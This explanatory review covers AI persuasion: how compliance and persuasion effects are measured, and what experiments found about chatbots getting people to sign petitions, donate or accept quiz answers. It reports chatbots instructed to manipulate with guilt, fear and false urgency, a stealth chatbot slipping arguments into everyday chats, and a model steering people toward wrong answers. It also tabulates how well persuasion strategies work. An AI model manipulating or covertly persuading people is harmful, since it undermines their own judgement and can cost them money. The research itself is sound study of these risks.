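# Persuasion by AI systems: how often people comply with messages, and how that changes over time

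## What counts as complying with a message?

Persuasion by AI systems is influence on what people think or do through AI-generated text, speech or images. It includes advertising copy, fraudulent emails, political messages and long conversations with a chatbot. People now encounter such content in chat assistants, customer service, social media and companion apps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Some of this influence helps people, and some harms them, financially or in more serious ways. Researchers want to know how many people do what a message asks, and whether that number rises or falls as such messages become routine. The answers to both questions depend on what counts as doing what a message asks.

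In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) arranged thousands of conversations between people and chatbots, on ten petitions, and recorded several things about each person. For example, a British adult might talk with a chatbot about elections for about seven minutes, then be asked on screen whether they would like to sign a real petition for seats in parliament to match how people vote.

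The person may come to agree more with the petition, which the researchers measured by asking for support on a seven-point scale before and after the chat. The person may also state an intention to sign, by answering yes when asked on screen. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered a first name, a last name and an email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign, and pressed the button. This took a minute and meant giving up a little privacy. It was more demanding to give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 for taking part in the study, or to click on the screen up to a hundred times to earn the campaign 3p a click.

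These behaviours are "costly" only in a relative sense. Hackenburg and colleagues describe them all as fairly low-cost, and nobody in their experiments gave up a day's wages or changed a medical treatment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, and the consequential act was also a donation of real money to charity.

Not everyone who reaches one rung of this ladder reaches the next. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions did (0.36 against 0.66 standard deviations, a unit explained below). A larger change in attitudes also doesn't necessarily lead more people to act. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that shifted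 attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns the weakest form of compliance, since the usual study asks people how far they agree with a statement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled only seven studies, and their outcomes ranged from intentions and compliance to ratings of how effective a message seemed. Rating a message as effective is not a form of compliance, because a person can admire an advertisement and buy nothing. So "AI is persuasive" can refer to quite different findings, depending on what a study measured.

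Compliance means doing what a message asks, such as signing, paying, clicking or choosing the suggested answer. The compliance rate is the share of a stated group who comply, so it depends on which group is counted. If a thousand people receive an email, two hundred open it and twenty of those sign, the rate is 2% of recipients or 10% of those who opened it.

The social psychologists Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as giving in to an explicit or implied request, and add the condition that the target recognises the pressure to respond in a certain way. Some AI persuasion doesn't meet this condition. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip arguments about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, into everyday conversations whenever it could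 do so without arousing suspicion. A user who came to agree with the chatbot had changed an attitude, but this didn't count as compliance. In the petition case, the chatbot was told to hide its persuasive aim, but it asked for the signature openly, so signing counts as compliance.

### How a language model comes to persuade

The chatbots in these experiments run on large language models. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text until it can write fluently and relevantly, then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to requests. A written instruction that the user never sees can be enough to make the model try to persuade them.

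In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 models changed people's agreement with political statements. The study covered 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with some statements from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model, then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The simplest instruction told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The team also trained some models specifically to persuade, but this kind of experiment doesn't require that training.

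A model can also persuade without being instructed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the risk that training on human approval rewards a model for manipulative answers that nobody asked for.

### Persuasion, manipulation and good advice

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that a person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. The term covers both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation.

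Philosophers don't agree on how to define manipulation. The main candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and there are cases that each has trouble explaining. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone deceives nobody, but people commonly count nagging as manipulation. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body isn't obviously manipulative, even if it works on feelings and conveys no new facts. Real conversations also combine different kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

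One chatbot might get a person to sign the petition by explaining how votes turn into seats, and another by falsely warning that the petition closes in ten minutes. Both signatures count equally toward the compliance rate.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measured the "compliance rate" of quiz takers whom a persuader tried to steer towards the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, or a person with an incentive to succeed. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, quiz takers complied 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human. When the persuader pushed right answers, compliance left people more accurate than those who took the quiz alone. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that people had learned something or that they had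 been misled, depending on whether the answers being pushed were correct.

A compliance rate also doesn't show which tactics were used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the same model under two kinds of instruction. One told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency; the other gave it the same hidden goal but prescribed no such tactics and told it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Both versions changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In conversations about money and health, the explicitly manipulative version did better on some measures of belief,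 so tactics can affect success.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, neither of which a compliance rate measures. In their view, manipulation always wrongs the person because it undermines their ability to deliberate, even when it fails or the result happens to be good. Persuasion can also cause harm without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone giving honest, well-reasoned advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, when nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

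Detecting manipulation therefore takes other evidence, such as transcripts, fact-checks or the person's own view once they know more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study design for measuring how that view changes. People talk to an AI agent with a concealed incentive, rate its advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, then learn about the incentive and rate the same advice again. A sharp fall in ratings suggests that they would not have accepted the advice with full information. It isn't proof, because learning about a hidden motive can also make people rate sound advice lower.

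### How an experiment puts a number on it

Some people would have signed the petition without any chatbot. To find out how many, researchers run a randomised experiment. They assign people by chance either to get the persuasive message or to join a control group that gets a neutral message or none. This makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, mood and everything else, so any later difference between them is due to the message, apart from chance variation. Researchers couldn't assume this if they compared people who chose to talk politics with a chatbot to people who didn't. In the petition experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI model, but on subjects like recycling or antibiotics, and then got the same request to sign.

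The persuasive effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups, and what it means depends on what the control group received. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read cards that leaned to one side. Their results therefore compare a chatbot with one-sided reading material and don't show how it compares with no message.

When the outcome is an act, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 6% of the control group sign and 10% of the group that received the message do, the effect is 4 percentage points, even though signing has gone up by two thirds. Studies of opinion, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, also use "percentage points" for steps on a 0 to 100 agreement scale. An average shift of ten on such a scale can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not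 mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

Different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert attitude change into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread around their average. With a bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Velez and colleagues report one result in three units. A single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote and counted neutral answers as no, the shift was 21 percentage points. A small change in attitude can produce a large change in votes because someone who goes from neutral to mildly in favour moves only one point on the scale but switches their vote.

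Each of these figures is an estimate from a limited number of people, and its confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected it. The 95% confidence interval for the 21-point estimate ran from 16.9 to 24.9. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Velez and colleagues' stealthy chatbot moved the same hypothetical vote by an estimated 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That interval includes zero, so the stealthy version may have had no effect on this measure. Confidence intervals account only for chance. They don't correct for a badly worded question, or for the fact that most of these studies pay participants for their attention, which Simon considers the harder thing to get in real life.

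### Four meanings of "over time"

"Does AI persuasion wear off?" can be a question about at least four different things.

Decay is the shrinking of an effect after the message ends. Researchers measure it by testing the same people again later, with no new message in between. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

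Repetition means that the same person sees the same message, or the same argument, repeatedly. Advertising researchers call the growth of an effect over early exposures "wear-in" and its later decline "wear-out". A clean test randomly assigns people to different numbers of exposures. Decay figures can't replace that test, because if half of an effect is gone after a month, a reminder might restore it fully or only annoy people.

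People may also learn across many encounters with different persuaders. They pick up persuasion knowledge, an understanding of how others try to influence them, and some respond with reactance, a resistance to messages that seem to threaten their freedom to choose. Researchers can test for this learning by giving experienced people a persuasion attempt they haven't seen before.

Compliance can also change across a whole population over years. A country's compliance rate can rise even as every individual in it grows warier, if AI systems get better at persuading faster than people get better at resisting, or if new users arrive who have never encountered these systems. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to different histories, so the evidence has to come from repeated surveys and records, without a proper control group.

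A single study can combine several of these. Velez and colleagues' stealthy chatbot could bring up its topic on different days over eight weeks, so the survey at the end measured the net effect of repetition and decay.

The same person can therefore be easier to persuade in one sense and harder in another. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who were not yet supporters, while signing rose mainly among people who were. Their checks suggest that a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't fully explain why supporters' attitudes moved less. For example, the chatbot will barely shift the opinion of a woman who already thinks that seats should match votes, but it may well get her signature. Her neighbour, who starts out doubtful, is more likely to warm to the idea without signing. Compliance can also change over time. If the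 woman gets a similar request every week for a year, she might still remember the chatbot's best argument and believe in the cause as firmly as ever, but delete the later emails unread.

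## How is the effect of a message on compliance measured?

Researchers express the persuasive effect of a message in several ways that are easy to mix up. A hypothetical campaign shows how they differ. A charity has 10,000 email addresses and wants signatures on a petition. It picks 5,000 at random and sends them a message written by an AI system. The other 5,000 people get nothing. Of the people sent the message, 2,000 (40%) open it. A month later, 300 people in that group have signed. In the group that got no message, 200 people have found the petition some other way and signed it.

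| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate among people sent the message | 300 / 5,000 | 6% |
| Signatures per opened email | 300 / 2,000 | 15% |
| Intention-to-treat effect | 6% − 4% | 2 pp |
| Effect among those reached | 2 pp / 0.40 | 5 pp |
| Persuasion rate | (0.02 / 0.40) × 1 / (1 − 0.04) | about 5.2% |
| Odds ratio | (300 / 4,700) / (200 / 4,800) | about 1.53 |

### From raw rates to effects

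The 15% figure overstates the message's effect because it includes signatures that would have come in without the message and divides the signatures of all 5,000 people by the 2,000 who opened the email. A sender might well report it anyway, since it is the largest percentage and needs no control group. If openers and non-openers were equally likely to sign without the message, 4% of the 3,000 non-openers, or 120 people, signed without reading it. That leaves 180 openers who signed, or 9% of the 2,000, and 80 of them would have signed regardless.

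*Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), describes a mail-order seller who published the response rates of his classified advertisements in 1912. Each advertisement carried a code that customers quoted when they replied, so he knew which advertisement they were answering. But he couldn't know how many of them would have ordered without seeing it. Response rates for online search advertising have the same limitation.

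The intention-to-treat effect is the rate in the group sent the message minus the rate in the control group. The charity gained 2 percentage points, or 100 signatures, by sending 5,000 emails, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.9 points. This is the safest of the effect measures because it compares the two groups as they were randomly assigned. The charity also needs it to judge whether sending the email was worth the cost.

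It says little about how persuasive the text was, since most people never saw it. If the email could only affect people who opened it, all 100 extra signatures came from the 2,000 openers, which makes the effect among those reached 5 points. Dividing by reach in this way depends on some assumptions, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide for field experiments, sets out:

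- Getting the email changes nothing for people who don't open it. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction. It fails if the subject line names the petition and some people go straight to the website.
- Nobody would read the message only if the charity had *not* sent it to them. Such people ("defiers") are hard to imagine here, but the assumption matters once some of the control group see the message too. If friends forwarded it to 10% of them, the charity should divide by the difference in reach, 0.40 − 0.10, and the effect becomes 6.7 points.

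The charity also has to count openings correctly. If some mail programs register an opening when nobody has looked at the email, and only 25% of people read it, the effect among readers is 8 points.

Comparing openers with non-openers gives the wrong answer because people choose whether to open the email. Suppose 7% of openers and 2% of non-openers would have signed anyway, the same 200 people in total. The email adds 5 points among openers, so 12% of them sign, compared with 2% of non-openers. That 10-point gap is twice the real effect.

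Dividing by reach makes the estimate less precise. According to EGAP's guide, as a rule of thumb, the standard error (the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate) grows by the same factor as the estimate, so the interval around the 5 points runs from about 2.9 to 7.1. The 5 points also apply only to the people this email reached; a phone call would have reached different people, perhaps with a different effect. In a real example, Velez and colleagues divided the 0.034 standard deviations from their eight-week experiment by the 51-point rise in the share of people who got a persuasive conversation, to get 0.068.

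### The persuasion rate

Some people who receive a message would have done what it asks anyway. In a 2007 study of Fox News and voting, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced a measure that excludes them. It is the share of the remaining recipients whom the message persuades to act.

If *f* is that share, *y₀* is the share who would act anyway, and *e* is the share of a group that receives the message, then the share of the group that acts is *y₀* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y₀*). In the invented campaign, 0.06 = 0.04 + 0.40 × *f* × 0.96, so *f* is about 5.2%. This is close to the 5 points because only 4% would have signed anyway.

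The persuasion rate can be much larger than the raw effect when most people already do what the message asks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the hypothetical example of a mailer that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received it, and 80% of people would vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. They apply the same formula to a 1998 experiment in New Haven, where door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2% although canvassers contacted only 27% of the households. The intention-to-treat effect was 2.4 points, the effect among those reached was about 8.9 points, and the persuasion rate, by their calculation, was 15.6%.

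Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, object that the usual formula does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any actual group of people, because it divides the effect among those reached by the share left to persuade in the whole population. The mailer's 50% is right only if the people who received it would have voted at the same 80% rate as everyone else without it. If only 40% of them would have voted, the mailer converted 10 in every 60 non-voters, or 17%. If a stronger mailer raised overall turnout by three points, the formula would give 150%, which is impossible. The objection matters much less where few people comply to begin with. In the petition campaign, a baseline of 7% instead of 4% among openers raises the estimate only from 5.2% to 5.4%.

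Jun and Lee also show that an experiment may reveal little about people who didn't read the message. Suppose the charity wants to know what the persuasion rate would be if everyone read the email. The lowest value that fits the data is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the share of the control group who didn't sign, 0.02 / 0.96, or 2.1%. The charity can calculate this without knowing how many people opened the email. The highest value is about 65%, because the 3,000 people who never opened the email might all have signed if they had read it. Both limits assume that the email doesn't put anyone off signing. If it persuaded 150 people and put off 50 who would otherwise have signed, the charity would see the same net gain of 100.

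### Odds ratios

The odds of signing are the number of people who sign divided by the number who don't. The email raised the odds from 200 / 4,800 to 300 / 4,700, an odds ratio of about 1.53. This is close to the ratio of the two signing rates, 1.5, because signing is rare. For a common act, an odds ratio of 1.53 doesn't mean that 53% more people comply. Starting from 50%, it would mean a rise to about 60.5%, which is 21% more people. That rise is 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the email.

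Akbulut and colleagues report their results on manipulation as odds ratios. These show whether the chatbot beat the comparison group, but readers can't convert them into a number of extra signatures without the underlying counts.

### What the control group gets

Suppose the charity had two more random groups of 5,000 people each. It sends one group a newsletter that doesn't mention the petition, and 225 sign, perhaps because the newsletter reminded them that the charity exists. It sends the other group a plain fact sheet on the petition's subject, and 275 sign. The effect of the AI-written email is 2 percentage points compared with no message, 1.5 compared with the newsletter and 0.5 compared with the fact sheet. All three figures are correct, but the first includes the effect of being contacted at all. Comparing the email with the newsletter removes that effect, and comparing it with the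 fact sheet leaves only what the AI-written message adds to ordinary written information.

The measured effect of a message depends on what the message is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 5,198 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, to watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or to watch an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video moved them by 0.349. The chatbot was therefore persuasive, but no more so than the teacher's video, since the difference of about 0.01 points could easily be due to chance.

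Experiments with chatbots often use a neutral conversation as the control, which equalises the time people spend, the effort of typing and any general effect of chatting with a fluent machine. The control conversation needs a neutral topic as well as neutral instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted after voice conversations, relative to a control group that had no conversation, even when the model was not instructed to persuade. If the control were an undirected chat on the same topic, the comparison would subtract part of the effect under study.

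The one-sided information cards in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are a stricter baseline than a neutral chat. In the health experiments, people who talked to the model that was not instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards.

A well-chosen placebo can also solve the problem that only some people open the message. EGAP's guide describes an experiment in which automated phone calls encouraged one group to vote and another to recycle. The researchers could see who picked up in each group, so they could compare people who answered the voting call with people who answered the recycling call. If the charity sent its newsletter under the same subject line as the petition email, it could likewise compare the people who opened each one.

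### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

Some studies have no control group and report only how much people changed, which can include change the message didn't cause. Suppose that a month before the campaign, 2% of each group had signed the charity's previous petition. Among people who got the email, the rate rose from 2% to 6%. Among people who got nothing, it rose from 2% to 4% over the same month, maybe because the issue was in the news. A study without the second group would report an effect of four points, but the email caused only two of them.

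Attitude scores can drift even within one sitting, as people think harder about a question the second time or try to look open-minded. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the control group's answers before and after correlated at 0.94. This shows that people largely kept their positions relative to one another, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had moved up by three points. Researchers can still use the earlier answers to make a comparison with a control group more precise, because adjusting for them removes much of the variation between people.

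### What can distort the comparison

People who work out that a study is about persuasion may report a change of mind to please the researchers, which would inflate the measured effect, or they may resist the message, which would shrink it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomly varied what 1,500 people were told about a chatbot that argued for a policy, and telling them it was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to know in advance. Asking for a real signature on a separate website helps, because few people will give out their email address just to be polite to a researcher. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* still found an effect on attitudes five to ten months later, which would be unlikely if people had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But most of the effect had faded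 by then, and politeness could explain some of the part that faded.

**Unequal dropout.** Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but the people who finish may differ. Suppose the charity could learn who signed only from a follow-up survey, and 500 people who found the email irritating refused to answer. If none of them had signed, the rate in the message group would become 300 / 4,500, or 6.7%, and the effect would appear to be 2.7 points instead of 2.

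Dropout of this kind also occurs in AI experiments, though usually on a smaller scale. In one study in *Just the Facts* (2026), on conversations about conspiracy theories, 3.72% of people in the main AI condition dropped out, against 0.83% and 0.98% in the other two conditions. These figures exclude people for whom the first call to the model failed. In the second study of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), dropout was 7.9% without a warning about AI persuasion, 10.3% with a general warning and 11.6% with a specific one. The researchers found weak evidence that the specific warning affected dropout, but excluding that group from their pooled analysis hardly changed the result.

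A more cautious remedy is to calculate bounds. The charity lost 10% of its message group and nobody from the control group, so it also removes 10% of the control group, or 500 people, and calculates the effect in the two most extreme cases. The effect is largest, at 6.7 points, if those 500 include everyone in the control group who signed, and smallest, at 2.2 points, if none of them signed. The range is wide because signing is rare, so a few hundred missing people can change the estimate a lot.

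Someone who already rates their agreement with a policy at 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points. In the contest between AI systems and human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers accept that this difference may partly reflect a lack of room to move up. Because of this ceiling, two studies can find different effects for the same chatbot if one recruited more people who already agreed.

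**Self-reported change.** Asking people whether a message persuaded them is easy but not very informative. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that perceived effectiveness rarely matches measured effectiveness, and criticise OpenAI for classing its o1 model as a "medium" persuasion risk mainly on the basis of raters' impressions. They prefer Anthropic's method of asking for people's views before and after an argument, but note that repeat participants were much more common among readers of human-written arguments than among readers of AI-written ones. Even honest self-reports can predict attitude change without predicting compliance. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions from which people said they had learned most also changed attitudes most (a correlation of 0.87), but were no better at getting signatures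 (−0.15).

In most experiments reach is close to 100%, because researchers pay people to read or chat. Their estimates are therefore closer to the effect among people who read the message (the charity's 5 points) than to the effect among everyone who was sent it (its 2 points). To predict the effect outside the laboratory, one has to multiply by the reach there: if only 5% of people opened the email, an effect of 5 points among readers would be a quarter of a point across everyone who received it. This assumes that people who are paid to take part respond like people who open an email out of interest. Chen and colleagues tried to account for the cost of reaching people, and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional campaign methods. They add that conventional methods were much easier to scale up.

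**Simulated persuadees.** Language models can stand in for the people being persuaded, which saves money and avoids manipulating anyone, but they may not make the same decisions as real people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both the real and the simulated message. The simulation matched eventual buyers closely. Among people who didn't buy, however, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Telling the model that it was allowed to lose interest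 didn't fix this, because it then simulated a loss of interest for the wrong customers.

This is a serious problem for measuring compliance, which depends on the people whom the simulation gets wrong. The persuading model may also behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in its conversations with them than in those with real people.

### Measuring change over time

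Suppose the charity emails the same 5,000 people every month, removing people from the list once they sign. The sign-up rate could fall even if nobody had changed, so a falling rate would not by itself show that people are learning to resist.

If 1,000 of the 5,000 people are easily persuaded and have a 20% chance of signing each time they get an email, while the other 4,000 have a 2.5% chance, the first email brings in 200 + 100 signatures, or 6%. The 4,700 people left on the list include only 800 of the easily persuaded, so the second email gets 5.5% and the third 5.0%. By the tenth email the rate is down to 3.2%, because most of the easily persuaded people have signed and left the list, even though each person is as persuadable as at the start.

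Conversely, if irritated people unsubscribe, the rate among those who stay may hold steady or rise while the average person grows more tired of the emails. The charity can avoid both errors by counting everyone it originally assigned and making a new request each time, so that people who complied before can comply again. A quiz, like the one with Claude and human persuaders, already does this, because people go on to the next question whether or not they took the last piece of advice.

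The requests also have to be equally difficult. If the charity asks for a signature in January and a donation in June, a lower rate in June shows only that donating is harder. Employers who test their staff with simulated phishing emails have the same problem when some emails are more convincing than others. A simple solution is to prepare several requests and randomise their order, so that each is as likely to come first as last.

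To measure how compliance changes over time, researchers can follow the same people or draw a fresh random sample for each measurement. Following the same people shows who changed, but the repeated questions may make them more alert, and some will drop out. Fresh samples avoid both problems, but they can show only that the population changed, not whether individuals changed or different people joined it.

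Measuring the effect of repetition requires randomizing the number of messages as well. People who have seen an advertisement twenty times usually spend more time where it appears, and they may differ from others in many other ways. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a clothing retailer randomly varied whether customers got 12 or 17 catalogues over eight months. The extra catalogues increased the number of purchases by 5% among customers who had bought often in the past and by 14% among those who had bought less often. Yet the persuasion rate, based on the share of customers who bought anything, was higher for the frequent buyers (7.0% against 4.3%), so which customers responded more depends on the measure.

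People may not see every message they are assigned. Someone assigned six emails might open two. According to EGAP's guide, dividing the effect by the share of people reached no longer works in this case, because people can be reached to many different degrees. It is safer to compare people by the number of messages they were assigned.

Every round of measurement needs its own control group. Suppose a charity emails people asking them to sign a petition. If 6% of recipients sign in January against 4% of the control group, and 5% sign in June against 3%, the raw rate has fallen but the email's effect is still two percentage points. The charity would learn most by randomly assigning people to get no emails, two or five, and then, on a single day, sending the same new request to a random half of each group. It could then compare how much the request affects people who had received different numbers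 of emails.

### How many people it takes

Small effects need large experiments. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (the experiment's "power"), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

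Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 6% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,860 people per group, or 3,720 in total, so the charity's 10,000 were more than enough.

A difference of two percentage points is harder to detect when compliance rates are near 50% than when they are low, because chance variation is greater. JMP's *Two Sample Proportions* gives a worked example in which distinguishing 8% from 6% takes 2,554 people per group. Distinguishing 51% from 49% takes about 9,800. Only about 200 per group are needed to distinguish 20% from 10%, because the difference is larger.

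When fewer people open a message, a study needs more participants to detect its effect. If only 20% of people opened the charity's email, the intention-to-treat effect would halve to one point, and the number of people needed per group would rise from 1,860 to about 6,700. Detecting the half-point difference between the AI-written email and the fact sheet would take about 34,000 people per group.

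Detecting a change in an effect is also much harder than detecting the effect itself. If the email's effect fell from 2 points in January to 1 point in June, with the control group at 4% both times, the charity would need about 14,200 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The total, nearly 57,000 people, is more than three times the number of responses in Hackenburg and colleagues' two petition experiments combined.

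## How often do people act when an AI system asks them to?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, a short conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The participants in both experiments were British adults recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Other researchers have found that AI systems did well at getting people to give to charity or buy something, but badly at getting them to repay a debt.

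### Signing petitions

Each of the 8,000 participants in the September experiment was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, one of five AI models to talk to, and a set of instructions for the model. The petitions included calls to reduce the risk of nuclear war, to oppose facial recognition and to let asylum seekers work. About a fifth of the participants were in the control group and chatted about a neutral subject. For the rest, the model gave information about the issue, gave information about the organisation behind the petition, or followed one of 200 persuasion prompts, chosen at random.

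The effects on other acts were smaller. The persuasive chats raised donations to the organisation by 8p on average, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus that people could give from. In the clicking task, people made 2.3 more clicks for the campaign out of a possible 100, but this result depended partly on a petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it. At the end, people could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation, which cost them nothing. All the persuasive models had instructions to get people to sign a petition, so the donations and clicks mostly show how much that persuasion also affected responses to other requests.

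The March experiment had 9,950 participants, a partly new set of models and two new petitions. The chats raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, the share of people who directed a 25p charity payment to the organisation by 6.1 points, and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The effect on signing was larger than before, but the researchers changed the models, petitions and instructions all at once, so this doesn't show that newer models are better at collecting signatures.

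Dropout is unlikely to explain these results. Only 4.0% of people in September and 2.9% in March left after random assignment, with no sign that the rate differed between models or strategies. The choice of control group matters more, because its members had talked about unrelated subjects such as recycling. The effects of 12.8 and 19.7 points therefore include whatever a good leaflet on the petition would have achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier results varied a lot.

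Against the one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues used, chatbots did better on petitions, but they didn't get significantly more people to donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, though participants didn't know that. People in the US and India had bonuses in their own currencies.)

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The March experiment compared eight strategies, most of them from research on what moves people to act. The researchers wrote each one into the model's instructions.

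| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the seven strategies below, as it saw fit | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
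| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Information on impact | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

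The strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would explain, but all were within 7.5 points of one another. Their effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. So at least one strategy raised signing by 16 points or more while hardly changing what people thought of the petition.

By contrast, telling the model to give facts about the issue made it better at changing attitudes but not at collecting signatures. In September, this approach raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly picked prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In March, it was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures.

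Hackenburg and colleagues also compared each version's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The versions that changed minds more did not consistently collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in September, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in March.

There are too few versions to rule out a real link. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 versions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on 15 versions would detect it about half the time, and a test on eight would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

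Chance variation also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so the margin of error on the difference between two strategies' signing rates could be as large as four points, more than half the range. And if all the strategies are about equally good at getting people to sign, there is little real variation in signing rates for anything to correlate with.

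The correlation compares versions of the chatbot, not people, so even if it were zero, the people who came to support a petition might still be the ones who signed it. The two experiments support a narrower claim, that the chatbot with the largest effect on attitudes may not be the one that collects the most signatures. The direct comparisons are better evidence for this than the correlation because they rest on thousands of individual decisions rather than eight or 15 data points.

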